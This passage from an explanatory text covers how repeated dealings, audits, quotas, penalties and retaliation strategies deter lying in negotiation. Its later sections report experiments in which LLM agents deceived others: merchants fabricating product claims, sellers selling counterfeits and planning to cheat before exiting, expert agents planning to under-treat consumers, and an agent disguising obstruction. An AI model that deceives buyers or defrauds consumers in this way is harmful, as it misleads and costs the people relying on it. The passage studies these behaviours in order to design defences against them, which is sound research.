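| 0.2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 8 |

Each time q halves, the seller must expect twice as many further deals. If q is zero, no amount of future business is enough.

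A buyer can raise q by paying for audits, and a few may be enough. If δ is 0.8 and an audit always uncovers a lie, checking one claim in ten keeps the seller honest. But audits of an honest seller find nothing, so the buyer will be tempted to stop paying for them, and a seller who guesses this will start lying. The buyer does better by committing to the audits in advance, for instance by writing them into the contract.

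Late exposure also weakens the deterrent, even when exposure is certain. Suppose the true cost of every job comes out, but only after five more jobs. A seller who has lied once knows it will lose the customer, so it may as well lie about every cheap job in the meantime. It gains 10 at once and an average of 5 on each of the next five jobs before it starts losing 25 a job. The threshold for δ is 0.77, which is higher than it would be if the buyer discovered one lie in five immediately.

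### When an honest seller looks like a liar

So far, the buyer has had either proof of a lie or no sign of one. Often it has only a hint, which may be wrong. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. Suppose a surveyor estimates the cost of every job for which the seller claims 60. The surveyor reports an overcharge half the time when the claim is false and one time in ten when it is true.

If the seller is honest, every bad report is a false alarm, and a buyer who understands the seller's incentives knows this. But the buyer still has to punish the seller for bad reports, because if they had no consequences, the seller would lose nothing by lying and would stop being honest.

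Green and Porter worked out this logic in 1984 for firms that hold back output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. In their equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price fall. The firms still respond to a low enough price with a spell of fierce competition, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

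The waste from false alarms depends on how harshly the buyer responds to a bad report. With δ at 0.9, an honest relationship without false alarms is worth 250 to the seller. An honest seller claims 60 for half its jobs, so a false alarm comes once in 20 jobs on average. This reduces the relationship's value to 172 if the buyer leaves for good after a bad report, but only to 239 if the buyer skips just the next job. The milder response is still enough to deter lying, because a lie brings a 50% chance of a bad report that costs the seller about 21.5, so the expected loss is 10.8 against a gain of 10. A harsher response would deter lies no better and would lose both parties more business.

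### Checking many claims together

When half the jobs really cost 60, a single claim of 60 doesn't show that the seller is lying. But an honest seller would make twenty such claims in a row only about once in a million series of twenty jobs. Repeated claims can therefore be evidence of lying even when nobody can check any one of them.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this idea into a rule that each party must make each claim as often as it would be true on average. A seller who is expected to have high costs half the time may claim them only half the time.

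Suppose the seller learns the costs of 20 jobs at the start and must label ten of them 60 and ten 40. It gets 80 for each job labeled 60 and 70 for each job labeled 40, a total of 1,500. Without the quota, it could label every job 60 and collect 1,600. With the quota, the total is the same whichever jobs the seller labels 60, so it gains nothing by lying, even if no one checks an invoice.

The quota does force some lies. Only 18% of 20-job series have exactly ten jobs that cost 60. If a series has twelve, an honest seller has to call two of them cheap. On average, an honest seller mislabels 1.8 of the 20 jobs, or 9%. With 100 jobs the share is 4%, and in general it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of jobs.

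In this example the seller has no reason to lie, but also no reason to put the right label on the right job, because every job goes ahead regardless. The seller does have a reason to label correctly in a bargaining example from the longer 2004 version of Jackson and Sonnenschein's paper. The seller values each item at 0 or 8 and the buyer values it at 10 or 2, with all values equally likely. They trade when the buyer's stated value is higher than the seller's, at a price midway between the two stated values.

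A seller whose item is worth 0 to it earns an average of 3 by admitting this. If it claims 8 instead, it loses the sale to a reluctant buyer but gets 9 from an eager one, for an average of 4.5. But under the quota, each such lie forces the seller to label an item worth 8 as worth 0 and sell it for an average of 3, a loss of 5. Across the two items, the seller earns 3.5 if it labels them honestly and loses 0.5 if it swaps the labels, so it wants to be as truthful as the quota allows. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove this for any target rule that can't be changed to benefit one party on average without hurting another, and show that the parties' payoffs approach the target as the number of deals grows.

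Unlike the threat of lost business, a quota works even if the seller doesn't fear discovery. It also doesn't unravel at the end of the series, because a seller who has used up its ten high claims can't make an eleventh in the last job. A quota does need someone who can hold the parties to it and count all the seller's claims. If the seller faces a different buyer every time, a marketplace could do this where no single buyer could.

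If the jobs come one by one, an impatient seller in the 20-job example would call the first ten expensive to get the extra money sooner. In the bargaining example, doing so would spoil profitable sales, and a patient enough seller would rather tell the truth.

The parties must also accept or refuse the whole series. Suppose a seller has ten items, the first five worth 8 to it and the last five worth 0. If it can withdraw items afterwards, it can label the first five as low-value and the last five as high-value, then withdraw the first five and complain that the quota forced it to price them too low. It keeps the valuable items and sells the others for an average of 4.5 each instead of 3.

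The method relies on two strong assumptions about costs. The first is that they are independent from job to job. If a rise in the price of steel makes every job this year cost 60, even an honest seller must understate half its costs, and its reports under the quota reveal nothing. The second is that whoever sets the quota knows how often costs are high. If the true share is 60% and the quota allows 50%, the seller must misstate about one job in ten, no matter how many jobs there are.

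Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, measured how much such errors matter. In one of their examples, a quota binds a doctor who chooses among three drugs for each of 200 patients. Chance variation in the patients' needs leads to the wrong drug for at most 10% of them in expectation. With many patients, a quota that is one percentage point too low for one drug makes fewer than 2% of prescriptions wrong. No other scheme without payments can offer a better guarantee. But *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that linking the decisions gains nothing if the designer knows nothing about how the cases relate to one another and guards against the worst possibility.

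With more than two possible costs, a forced lie can also lead to others. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original theorem to account for this. Suppose a seller must claim a low, a medium and a high cost once each across three jobs, when the true costs are low, low and medium. The seller could meet the quota with one lie, by reporting a low-cost job as high. But it may prefer two smaller exaggerations, reporting a low-cost job as medium and the medium-cost job as high. The share of lies still shrinks to zero as the number of jobs grows, and the original theorem holds when there are only two possible costs. Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined scheme for buyers and sellers in which the remaining losses shrink much faster, exponentially in the number of deals.

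### A penalty based on complaints

Online marketplaces rarely know the true distribution of what sellers might claim, but they do receive complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether complaints alone could keep AI merchants honest. In their simulated market, LLM agents wrote listings for products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each agent saw its rivals' listings and some of the product's true attributes, and could add other claims. An added claim counted as a fabrication if the product's full record, which the platform never saw, did not support it. The models were Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama-3.3-70B from Meta and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, all well behind today's best.

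Telling the merchants to be honest achieved little. With a standard honesty instruction and pressure to compete, fabrication rates still ranged from 63% to 80%. Yang and colleagues then tried six wordings, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. A warning that described the reputation penalty helped most. When the merchants were also told to win at all costs, this warning reduced the fabrication rate to 43% for Gemini and 48% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the rate stayed at 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma. The platform could not rely on buyers to avoid false listings either. When the same four models acted as buyers, they strongly preferred listings with invented features to honest ones.

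The platform sees only the share of buyers who complain, and some complaints are mistakes. Write H for the harm a merchant does, which rises with its fabrication and with its reputation, because a trusted merchant reaches more buyers. If a misled buyer complains with probability a and a satisfied one with probability b, the complaint rate is

D = aH + b(1 − H),

plus random noise. The merchant's reputation, r, lies between 0 and 1 and appears to it as a rating of up to five stars. Reputation recovers a little each round and then falls by the penalty

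c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall severity. Buyers buy less from merchants with low ratings.

The tolerance band, τ, protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. The platform estimates b from the merchants who attract the fewest complaints, adds a margin, and ignores any complaint rate below the total, about 7.5% in the study. Honest merchants kept all of their sales under this rule. They kept only 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the band, and 91% under a strong flat penalty. The band avoids the waste that Green and Porter described, but it also lets small lies go unpunished.

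The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty grow with reputation. The study assumes that buyers question a trusted merchant's claims less, so a misled buyer is less likely to complain as the merchant's rating rises. This lowers q in the deterrence condition, and the platform compensates by increasing the loss. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, so for the same excess of complaints, a merchant with a perfect reputation receives 4.6 times the penalty of one with none. A real platform would have to guess λ, because it can't see which of the buyers who didn't complain were misled.

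A calculating merchant can still lie just enough to stay inside the band. If the band is (1 + m)b, where m is the margin, the harm that goes unpunished is

H = mb/(a − b).

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 55% of misled buyers complain, and the margin is a half. The band is then 7.5%, and a merchant can mislead 5% of buyers without penalty. This share grows as complaints become less informative. In the study, the best strategy that avoided the penalty misled 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions, 8.8% when only 30% of misled buyers complained, and 12.5% when mistaken complaints were four times as common. If misled buyers hardly complain more often than satisfied ones, the penalty stops working.

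The LLM merchants could not carry out this strategy. When Yang and colleagues told them to exploit the band, they fabricated 47–77% of their added claims and their ratings collapsed. They also misled 24–35% of buyers, doing far more damage than merchants who used the strategy skillfully would have.

A penalty deters an agent only if the agent responds to it. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared four conditions over six rounds:

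| Condition | Does lying lower the merchant's reputation? | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | A general prompt to reflect |
| C | Yes | The same general prompt |
| D | Yes | A note about the merchant's own reputation and sales |

In condition D, the merchant received a note after a round in which its rating fell, with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. The prompts in B and C appeared at the same points and were the same length.

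The general prompt made almost no difference, and neither did the penalty on its own. Merchants in C fabricated about as much as those in B, although their lies now lost them sales. Fabrication fell only in D. In a version that kept the lesson in the merchant's memory, it fell on a scale from 0 to 1 by about 0.6 for Gemma and Llama, and by 0.34 and 0.17 for the other two models. Without that memory, merchants went back to fabricating whenever their ratings recovered.

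Explaining the penalty reduced fabrication much less than the note did. Yang and colleagues told some merchants in every round that fabrication lowers reputation, which reduces sales. These merchants often wrote about correcting themselves, but their fabrication rate stayed near 0.5. With the note, the rate fell to between 0.06 and 0.31.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, since they lied when lying carried no penalty and held back when it lost them sales. One of their side results makes this doubtful, because when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the change, with the fall in ratings mainly determining when the note appears. On either reading, the merchants in condition C lost sales round after round and changed course only when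 a message drew their attention to the loss, unlike the calculating seller of the deterrence condition.

### When quality shows after the sale

Buyers in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had much better evidence. In its simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, each buyer learned a product's true quality after paying for it and could give the seller a public thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The platform fixed prices, so sellers could compete only on quality and on what they said about it.

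A seller earned 4 on an honest high-quality product, 1 on an honest low-quality one, and 6 on a low-quality product advertised as high-quality. The deceived buyer lost 4. A lie therefore earned the seller 2 more than the best honest sale. If a seller had lost all its later business after one lie, a δ of 0.33 would have been enough to deter lying. But a single thumbs-down in a long record does far less damage than that, and ratings could appear only after a delay.

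With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales in an average run were counterfeit, or 13%. Lei and colleagues then let sellers stake 8 on the truth of a listing. A buyer could pay a fee of 1 to challenge the listing and would take the stake if the seller had lied. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 sales, or 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

The stake works because the penalty falls in the same deal as the lie. A seller earns 6 from a lie that goes unchallenged and loses 2 from one that a buyer challenges. Honesty is therefore the better choice if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false listings, even for a seller who doesn't care about future deals. This matters most near the end of the market, when ratings become less of a deterrent. When Lei and colleagues questioned sellers about their plans in the market with ratings alone, all of them said they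 intended to cheat before leaving, and 43% said they intended to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings appeared. Such questions may themselves prompt a model to consider cheating, so the sellers' actual sales are better evidence than their stated plans.

Stakes nearly eliminated counterfeits when sellers were under financial pressure from higher platform fees or debt, but not when the pressure came from a price war. In the price war runs, there were 8 counterfeit sales with stakes and about 10 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Each condition had only five runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The method also depends on buyers being able to prove what they received, so it could not settle a challenge to a seller's claim about its lowest acceptable price.

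### When buyers cannot tell what they needed

A car owner may never learn whether the gearbox needed replacing. Economists call repairs like this credence goods, because the customer has to take the expert's word for what was necessary even after the work is done. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 agents to simulate such markets, each with four experts and four consumers.

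Every consumer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts could tell which. A thorough treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only a small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer. A consumer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. The expert could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the thorough treatment for a small one, or charging for the thorough treatment after giving the cheap one.

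Consumers can detect some of these kinds of fraud but not others. A consumer who pays for the thorough treatment and has their problem solved can't tell whether the cheap treatment would have been enough, or whether they were given the cheap one. But a big problem that gets the cheap treatment remains unsolved, and the consumer sees this immediately in their earnings.

In single encounters, experts told to maximise their own payoff always planned to cheat, and so did experts with no stated goal. Consumers stayed away from both, and the market collapsed. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all consumers entered by the fourth round, yet the selfish experts still planned to under-treat almost everyone with a big problem.

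In half of the repeated markets, consumers could recognise each expert from one round to the next. They could then avoid an expert that had failed them, though they couldn't see how it had treated others. With selfish experts, consumers did worse when they had this information, together earning 55 over the 16 rounds, compared with 160 when the experts were anonymous. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. With experts that had no stated goal, consumers did better when they could recognise them, earning 184 rather than 103. These experts also planned somewhat less fraud when they were recognisable, though still a great deal.

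Everyone knew there would be 16 rounds, so backward induction predicts that selfish experts will cheat throughout and that consumers, expecting this, will refuse to pay more than 3. Prices for the thorough treatment never fell that far. The consumers seem to have considered how low a price was rather than what incentive it gave the expert.

Preventing one kind of fraud did not reliably help either. Erlei and Meub ran markets in which consumers could see which treatment they had received and experts had to charge the matching price, which rules out overcharging. In theory, this should also lead experts to set prices that give them no reason to choose the wrong treatment, but the agents did not follow that reasoning. When the experts had no stated goal, total earnings were lower than in the unregulated market, at 242 instead of 322 with recognisable experts and 129 instead of 234 with anonymous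 ones. In comparable experiments with people, such rules and the chance to build a reputation have helped more consistently.

Changing the experts' goal did curb fraud. Experts told to care about fairness or about the joint payoff rarely under-treated anyone, whether or not consumers could recognise the expert. Selfish experts had no reason to stop under-treating, because consumers kept buying whenever the price looked low enough, even though an unsolved problem exposed the expert responsible.

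## How the deceived party can retaliate

Exposure hurts a liar only if the deceived party then treats the liar differently. A buyer who learns that the seller claimed a cost of 60 for a job that cost 40 can disbelieve the seller's next claim, demand proof of it, refuse the next job, or stop dealing with the seller altogether. How well each response deters lying depends on how much the seller loses from it.

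Disbelief alone is a weak penalty. If the buyer pays 70 for the next job whatever the seller claims, the seller gains 30 when the job costs 40 and 10 when it costs 60. That averages 20 instead of 25, so the seller loses 5, half of what the lie earned. Demanding an invoice prevents the next lie but is an even weaker penalty, because a seller who has gone back to telling the truth loses nothing by producing one. The demand deters only if proof is expensive for the seller, for example if it must pay for an audit of every later job. Refusing the next job takes away the seller's whole average gain of 25, but the buyer also goes without the job.

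### Four rules for retaliating

Game theorists have studied retaliation mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can only cooperate or defect. Four strategies from that work have close equivalents in negotiation.

| Strategy | Rule | A buyer who follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | Refuses one job after an exposed lie, then trusts the seller again |
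| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good | Leaves after the first exposed lie |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Play tit-for-tat, but let some defections pass at random | Refuses a job after, say, two exposed lies in three |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeat the last move if it paid well, otherwise switch | Refuses a job after a lie, then tries trust again because refusing earned nothing |

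The thresholds in earlier sections mostly assumed grim trigger, under which an exposed liar loses 25 on every later job. Tit-for-tat takes away only one job. If δ is 0.9, that job is worth 22.5 to the seller today, so the threat outweighs the gain of 10 if at least 44% of lies come to light. When fewer do, the buyer has to refuse more jobs after each exposed lie:

| Share of lies found out | Jobs the buyer must refuse (δ = 0.9) |
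|---|---|
| Half | 1 |
| One in five | 3 |
| One in ten | 6 |
| One in twenty | 21 |

If only one lie in twenty-five comes to light, even leaving for good is not enough.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first. Entrants, most of them experts in game theory, submitted 14 programs. Each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. In each round, both programs earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned none. The program with the most points overall won.

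Tit-for-tat, which the mathematician Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and came first. It averaged 504 points a match, where unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. For the second tournament, Axelrod told entrants what had happened in the first but not how long the matches would be. The field grew to 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again.

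Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand. Negotiators could apply this by never lying first, retaliating after the first lie they discover, trusting again once the other side is honest, and being predictable enough for the other side to foresee the retaliation.

Later work suggested that tit-for-tat's victory depended more on the tournament's format. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) pointed out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Rapoport who submitted the program.) They divided the first tournament's 15 programs into three groups of five and had the group winners meet in a final. Across all 756,756 possible draws, tit-for-tat won 11% of the finals and the original runner-up won 30%. In the original format, the ranking of the nice programs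 had depended largely on how each fared against two of the other programs.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, which put tit-for-tat last. This ranking is a poor test for a negotiator, who wants good deals and has no particular reason to do better than its counterpart. Their point about the two influential programs matters more, because it means a slightly different set of opponents could have produced another winner.

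Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code from the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which mostly plays like tit-for-tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, won another 31%. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They note that this test is somewhat unfair, since the entrants had not designed their programs to handle errors.

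In an error-free tournament of 272 strategies, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places. Borufsen's program placed 16th, the highest of the original entries. Tit-for-tat seems to do best when most of the other players are already inclined to cooperate. Players in the tournaments also saw every defection immediately, which suits a strategy that responds only to the last move. A buyer who learns of only one lie in five benefits much less from tit-for-tat.

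### When an honest statement is mistaken for a lie

Suppose two firms, A and B, do a job for each other every month. Each states its cost, and the other buys at the usual midpoint price. Both play tit-for-tat, so each refuses the other's job in the month after the other lies or refuses. In the second month, A truthfully states a cost of 60, but a faulty estimate leads B to believe the job cost 40.

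| Month | Does A buy from B? | Does B buy from A? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Both are honest |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | B mistakes A's honest claim for a lie |
| 3 | Yes | No | B punishes the supposed lie |
| 4 | No | Yes | A answers B's refusal |
| 5 | Yes | No | B answers A's refusal |
| 6 | No | Yes | A answers B's refusal |

The pattern has no end. From the third month on, the firms lose half their trade, although neither has ever lied.

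The damage is also severe in the tournament game. If a mistake can turn any move into its opposite, two tit-for-tat players both cooperate about a quarter of the time, alternate as above half the time, and both defect a quarter of the time. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they tossed coins, instead of the 3 they would earn by always cooperating. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run, because the players need a second mistake to end the retaliation caused by the first, and they then wait longer for it.

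If each firm forgives one offence in three, the cycle of retaliation that follows a misunderstanding ends after two refused jobs on average. But a seller who knows that the buyer forgives a third of exposed lies has less to fear. With δ at 0.9, one refused job deters lying only if at least 67% of lies are exposed, up from 44% without forgiveness.

The tournament's payoffs also limit how generous a player can be. A patient opponent who defects once and then makes amends gains 2 points, and loses 3 if the player retaliates. If the player forgives more than a third of defections, the opponent's expected loss is less than 2, so the opponent gains on average by defecting occasionally.

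Win-stay-lose-shift recovers in a different way. When two players use it and one misreads a move, one player defects in the next round and both defect in the round after that. Both then do badly, so they switch back to cooperating. Its weakness is that it also keeps switching back to cooperation against someone who always defects, so a buyer using it would trust a habitual liar on every other job.

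Negotiators can talk, a remedy the tournament programs lacked. B can tell A why it refused the job, and A can show its invoice. This helps only if B has something to check, since a liar would also claim to be innocent.

### Whether the threat is believable

A threat has to be worth carrying out once it has failed to deter. Tit-for-tat usually fails this test. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players in the tournament game has just defected. If the victim retaliates, the two alternate defections, and the victim earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). If the victim forgives, both go back to cooperating, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). Forgiving is better whenever δ is above 2/3.

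The original offender faced the same two streams of points when it decided whether to defect, so tit-for-tat deters it only if δ is at least 2/3. Above that value, the victim would do better not to carry out the threat, and it gains from retaliating only when δ is too low for the threat to deter. Two tit-for-tat players can therefore be in equilibrium as long as nobody defects, even though one of them would want to abandon the strategy after a defection. Game theorists call strategies "subgame perfect" only if nobody would want to abandon them after any history, including one that contains a defection.

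One repair is for the offender to accept a single retaliation without retaliating in turn. The victim then earns 5 once and 3 from then on, so it has an incentive to retaliate. This works if the offender knows what it did, but it does not help firm A, which was honest and sees B's refusal as the first offence.

In the running example, the threat to walk away has a similar problem. A seller who always claims 60 still leaves the buyer a gain of 20 on every job. If there is no other seller, a buyer who leaves for good gives up that gain and gets nothing in return, so the seller has reason to expect the buyer to come back.

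A short refusal can still be credible if the buyer believes that giving in would make matters worse. Suppose that if the buyer returns early, the seller will conclude that the buyer tolerates lies and claim 60 from then on, leaving the buyer with 20 a job. If the buyer holds out for n jobs, the two return to honest dealing, which is worth 25 a job to the buyer. The buyer prefers to hold out if 25δⁿ is at least 20. With δ at 0.9, that allows two refused jobs but not three. When only one lie in five is detected, however, it takes three refused jobs to deter the seller, so the longest credible refusal is too short.

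If the buyer can replace the liar with an honest second seller, leaving raises its gain from 20 to 25 a job. With δ at 0.9, the extra 5 a job is worth 50 today, so the threat to leave becomes believable if finding and vetting a replacement costs less than 50.

Renegotiation weakens threats further. The exposed seller can apologise to the buyer and propose a fresh start, and each would then gain 25 on average on the next job instead of nothing. If both expect such proposals always to succeed, the seller loses nothing by lying. The harsher the punishment, the more both parties gain by calling it off. With δ at 0.9, each loses 25 from one refused job and 250 from ending the relationship.

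A punishment is more likely to last if it transfers money from the seller to the buyer instead of ending trade. The buyer could keep dealing with the liar but pay a flat 70 for each of the next three jobs. The buyer would gain an average of 30 per job instead of 25, so it would have no reason to end the punishment early. The seller would lose about 12 in present value, which is enough to deter a lie that is sure to be discovered. If only one lie in five is discovered, even a permanent price of 70 is too mild, but a price of 65 for eight jobs would be enough.

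A buyer who profits from punishing lies may accuse an honest seller of lying. If only the buyer sees the evidence, the seller can't tell whether the buyer has found a lie or wants an excuse for a discount. The parties need evidence that both can inspect, or a third party to judge the evidence.

### How people treat an exposed liar

People often punish lies even when it costs them money. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (2000), Boles, Croson and Murnighan paired 220 business students anonymously by computer, and each pair played four ultimatum games. The proposer divided $27, then $47, $25 and $13. If the responder refused an offer, the proposer got nothing and the responder got a fallback payment of $1 to $5. Before each offer, the responder could send a message, and the proposer could send one with the offer.

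In some pairs, the responder knew the sum to be divided. In others, it knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, so the proposer could pretend it was small. Some of these responders learned the true sums after the second game, and others never did. The experimenters varied what proposers knew about responders' fallback payments in the same way.

Both sides used deception in about 14% of their opportunities, but proposers told outright lies more often. Boles and colleagues scored each message from 0 for no deception to 2 for an outright lie.

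| Who knew the private information? | Proposers' average score | Responders' average score |
|---|---|---|
| The other side knew it from the start | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| The other side learned it later | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The other side never learned it | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Deception was highest when the information stayed hidden for good, but it depended mostly on whether the other side already knew the information. Whether the truth came out later made much less difference, and almost no difference for responders. The experiment was not a clean test of deterrence, because participants at first expected only two games and learned about the other two after the first revelation. They therefore had no reason to fear retaliation in a third game when they told their early lies.

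In the third game, responders who had learned of a proposer's lie accepted only 36% of that proposer's offers, compared with 79% when the lie had stayed hidden. They rejected more offers even though exposed liars offered half the money on average, slightly more than undetected liars did. Refusing also hurt the responders. Those who had discovered a lie earned $6.45 in that game, while those who had been deceived without learning of it earned $11.05.

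Proposers whose lies were exposed may well have lost more than they gained by lying. When $47 was at stake, proposers offered about $3 less to responders who didn't know the sum. The fall in acceptances cost an exposed liar roughly $5 in the third game. This comparison is crude, because the $3 is an average over all proposers, including honest ones, and the acceptance rates come from only 11 exposed and 14 unexposed liars.

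The punishment did little to reform the liars. Exposed proposers raised their offers somewhat more than unexposed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only seven liars apologised in the last two games, five of whom had been exposed. If the liars did not foresee that their offers would be rejected, the threat of rejection could hardly have deterred them from lying.

Responders with another game to come might have refused offers to earn a reputation for toughness. In 2003, Brandts and Charness's *Truth or Consequences* removed that motive by never pairing the same two people twice. The sender first said, in a non-binding message, whether it would make a generous or a selfish choice. If the receiver went along, a generous choice gave the sender 6 units and the receiver 9, while a selfish choice gave the sender 12 and the receiver 3. After a selfish choice, the receiver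 could give up 1 of its 3 units to cut the sender's 12 to 2. Each unit was worth $1.50.

A broken promise made punishment about twice as likely. When receivers decided in advance how to respond to each possible choice, 28% punished a selfish choice that followed a generous announcement, and 12% punished a selfish choice that the sender had announced openly. When they reacted to a choice the sender actually made, the figures were 56% and 27%, though from only 38 cases. In each comparison the money at stake was identical, so the difference came from the false announcement. People who had not deceived anyone as senders were nearly four times as likely to punish deception.

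In the sessions with actual choices, senders who promised generosity and then acted selfishly earned 6.4 on average, compared with 8.7 for those who announced their selfishness and 6.5 for those who kept a generous promise. Senders had little to gain from a false promise because almost all receivers went along whatever the sender announced.

Many people seem to dislike deception enough to pay to punish it, which makes their threats more credible than the calculating buyer's. But punishment was cheap in this experiment. A receiver gave up 1 unit to take 10 from the sender, whereas the buyer in the running example gives up 20 to take 40 from a liar on a cheap job. Brandts and Charness expect people to punish less when punishment costs more relative to the harm it does.

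### Promising a reward instead

A negotiator can also use the next deal as a reward. Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues (2007), in *Negotiating using rewards*, designed programs that offer or ask for concessions in a later negotiation to settle the present one. In their example, a dealer promises a customer who wants a red car at least 10% off next year's servicing if he or she takes a blue one instead. Ramchurn and colleagues chose rewards over threats partly because threats tend to break down relationships and may not be carried out.

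In simulations, pairs of programs bargained twice, and the second negotiation took place only if the first succeeded. Programs that tailored their promises to what the other side valued most always reached a deal, after an average of 26 offers. Programs with standard bargaining tactics needed 547 offers and failed 13% of the time. The two sides' expected combined gain rose from 1.60 to 2.02.

These programs always kept their promises, and the design relies on an institution or arbitrator to check that they do. Without one, a promised reward is another statement the other side has to trust. Once the dealer has sold the blue car, it would rather not honor the discount, and only the prospect of further business gives it a reason to.

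Rewards can also encourage honesty, though monetary rewards are expensive. The buyer in the running example could promise a bonus on the next job whenever the seller admits that a job costs 40. The buyer doesn't need to detect lies, because a seller whose cost is 60 would lose 10 on this job by claiming 40. But the bonus has to be worth at least 10 today to match the gain from lying, so the buyer pays as much as if it had believed the lie.

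A cheaper option is to promise the next job to a seller whose invoice supports its claim, since the buyer needs somebody to do that job anyway. This is the threat of refusal restated as a reward, and it has the same weakness, because a buyer with no other seller would want to give the job to a liar too.

### How AI agents respond to bad behaviour

Early evidence suggested that language models punished harshly. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now long out of date, play ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 faced a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, much like a player using the grim trigger strategy. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the currency made no difference.

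The result is not clear evidence of retaliation. The number of rounds was known, so defecting throughout also follows from backward induction, and a player who defects against a steady cooperator earns the most. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. But when they added one sentence saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round.

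Forgiveness helps little if an agent cannot tell a bad partner from a merely difficult one. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether LLM agents could learn the difference over repeated negotiations and act on it. Five parties negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues, such as budget and location, with four options per issue, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One party secretly wanted no deal and disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Every project had at least one deal that all four honest parties could accept and pass without the obstructor.

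After each negotiation, the agents privately scored their trust in each other from 0 to 1, and only these scores carried over to the next negotiation. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of setting the scores: a fixed set of questions about conduct, the model's own criteria, and an older reputation formula applied to the model's observations. They focused on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both well behind the current leading models.

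The agents soon identified the obstructor. By the fifth negotiation, they gave it the lowest score in between 82.5% and 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method. Yet the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals with any scoring method. Sarker and colleagues then added guidance on what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. When the models used their own criteria for trust, the percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal were as follows.

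| Model | Honest parties told to bargain hard | No scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Two of four | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | One of four | 45.5 | 45.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two of four | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One of four | 36.5 | 48.5 | 52.5 |

Grok clearly benefited from the guidance, but Gemini did not. Gemini was, however, better at spotting the obstructor with this method. To find out whether the guidance had simply led to better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had produced. With one hard bargainer, the deal rate still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Guidance with random scores did not significantly improve on having no scores. The agents therefore needed both accurate scores and instructions for using them.

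The obstructor deceived the others about its aim, not its costs or its limit. The usual retaliation, refusing to deal, would not have worked because the obstructor wanted no deal. The useful response was to stop seeking its vote and settle with the others. The obstructor's objective was also fixed regardless of what the others thought of it, so the study measures how well agents protect themselves, not whether they deter deception.

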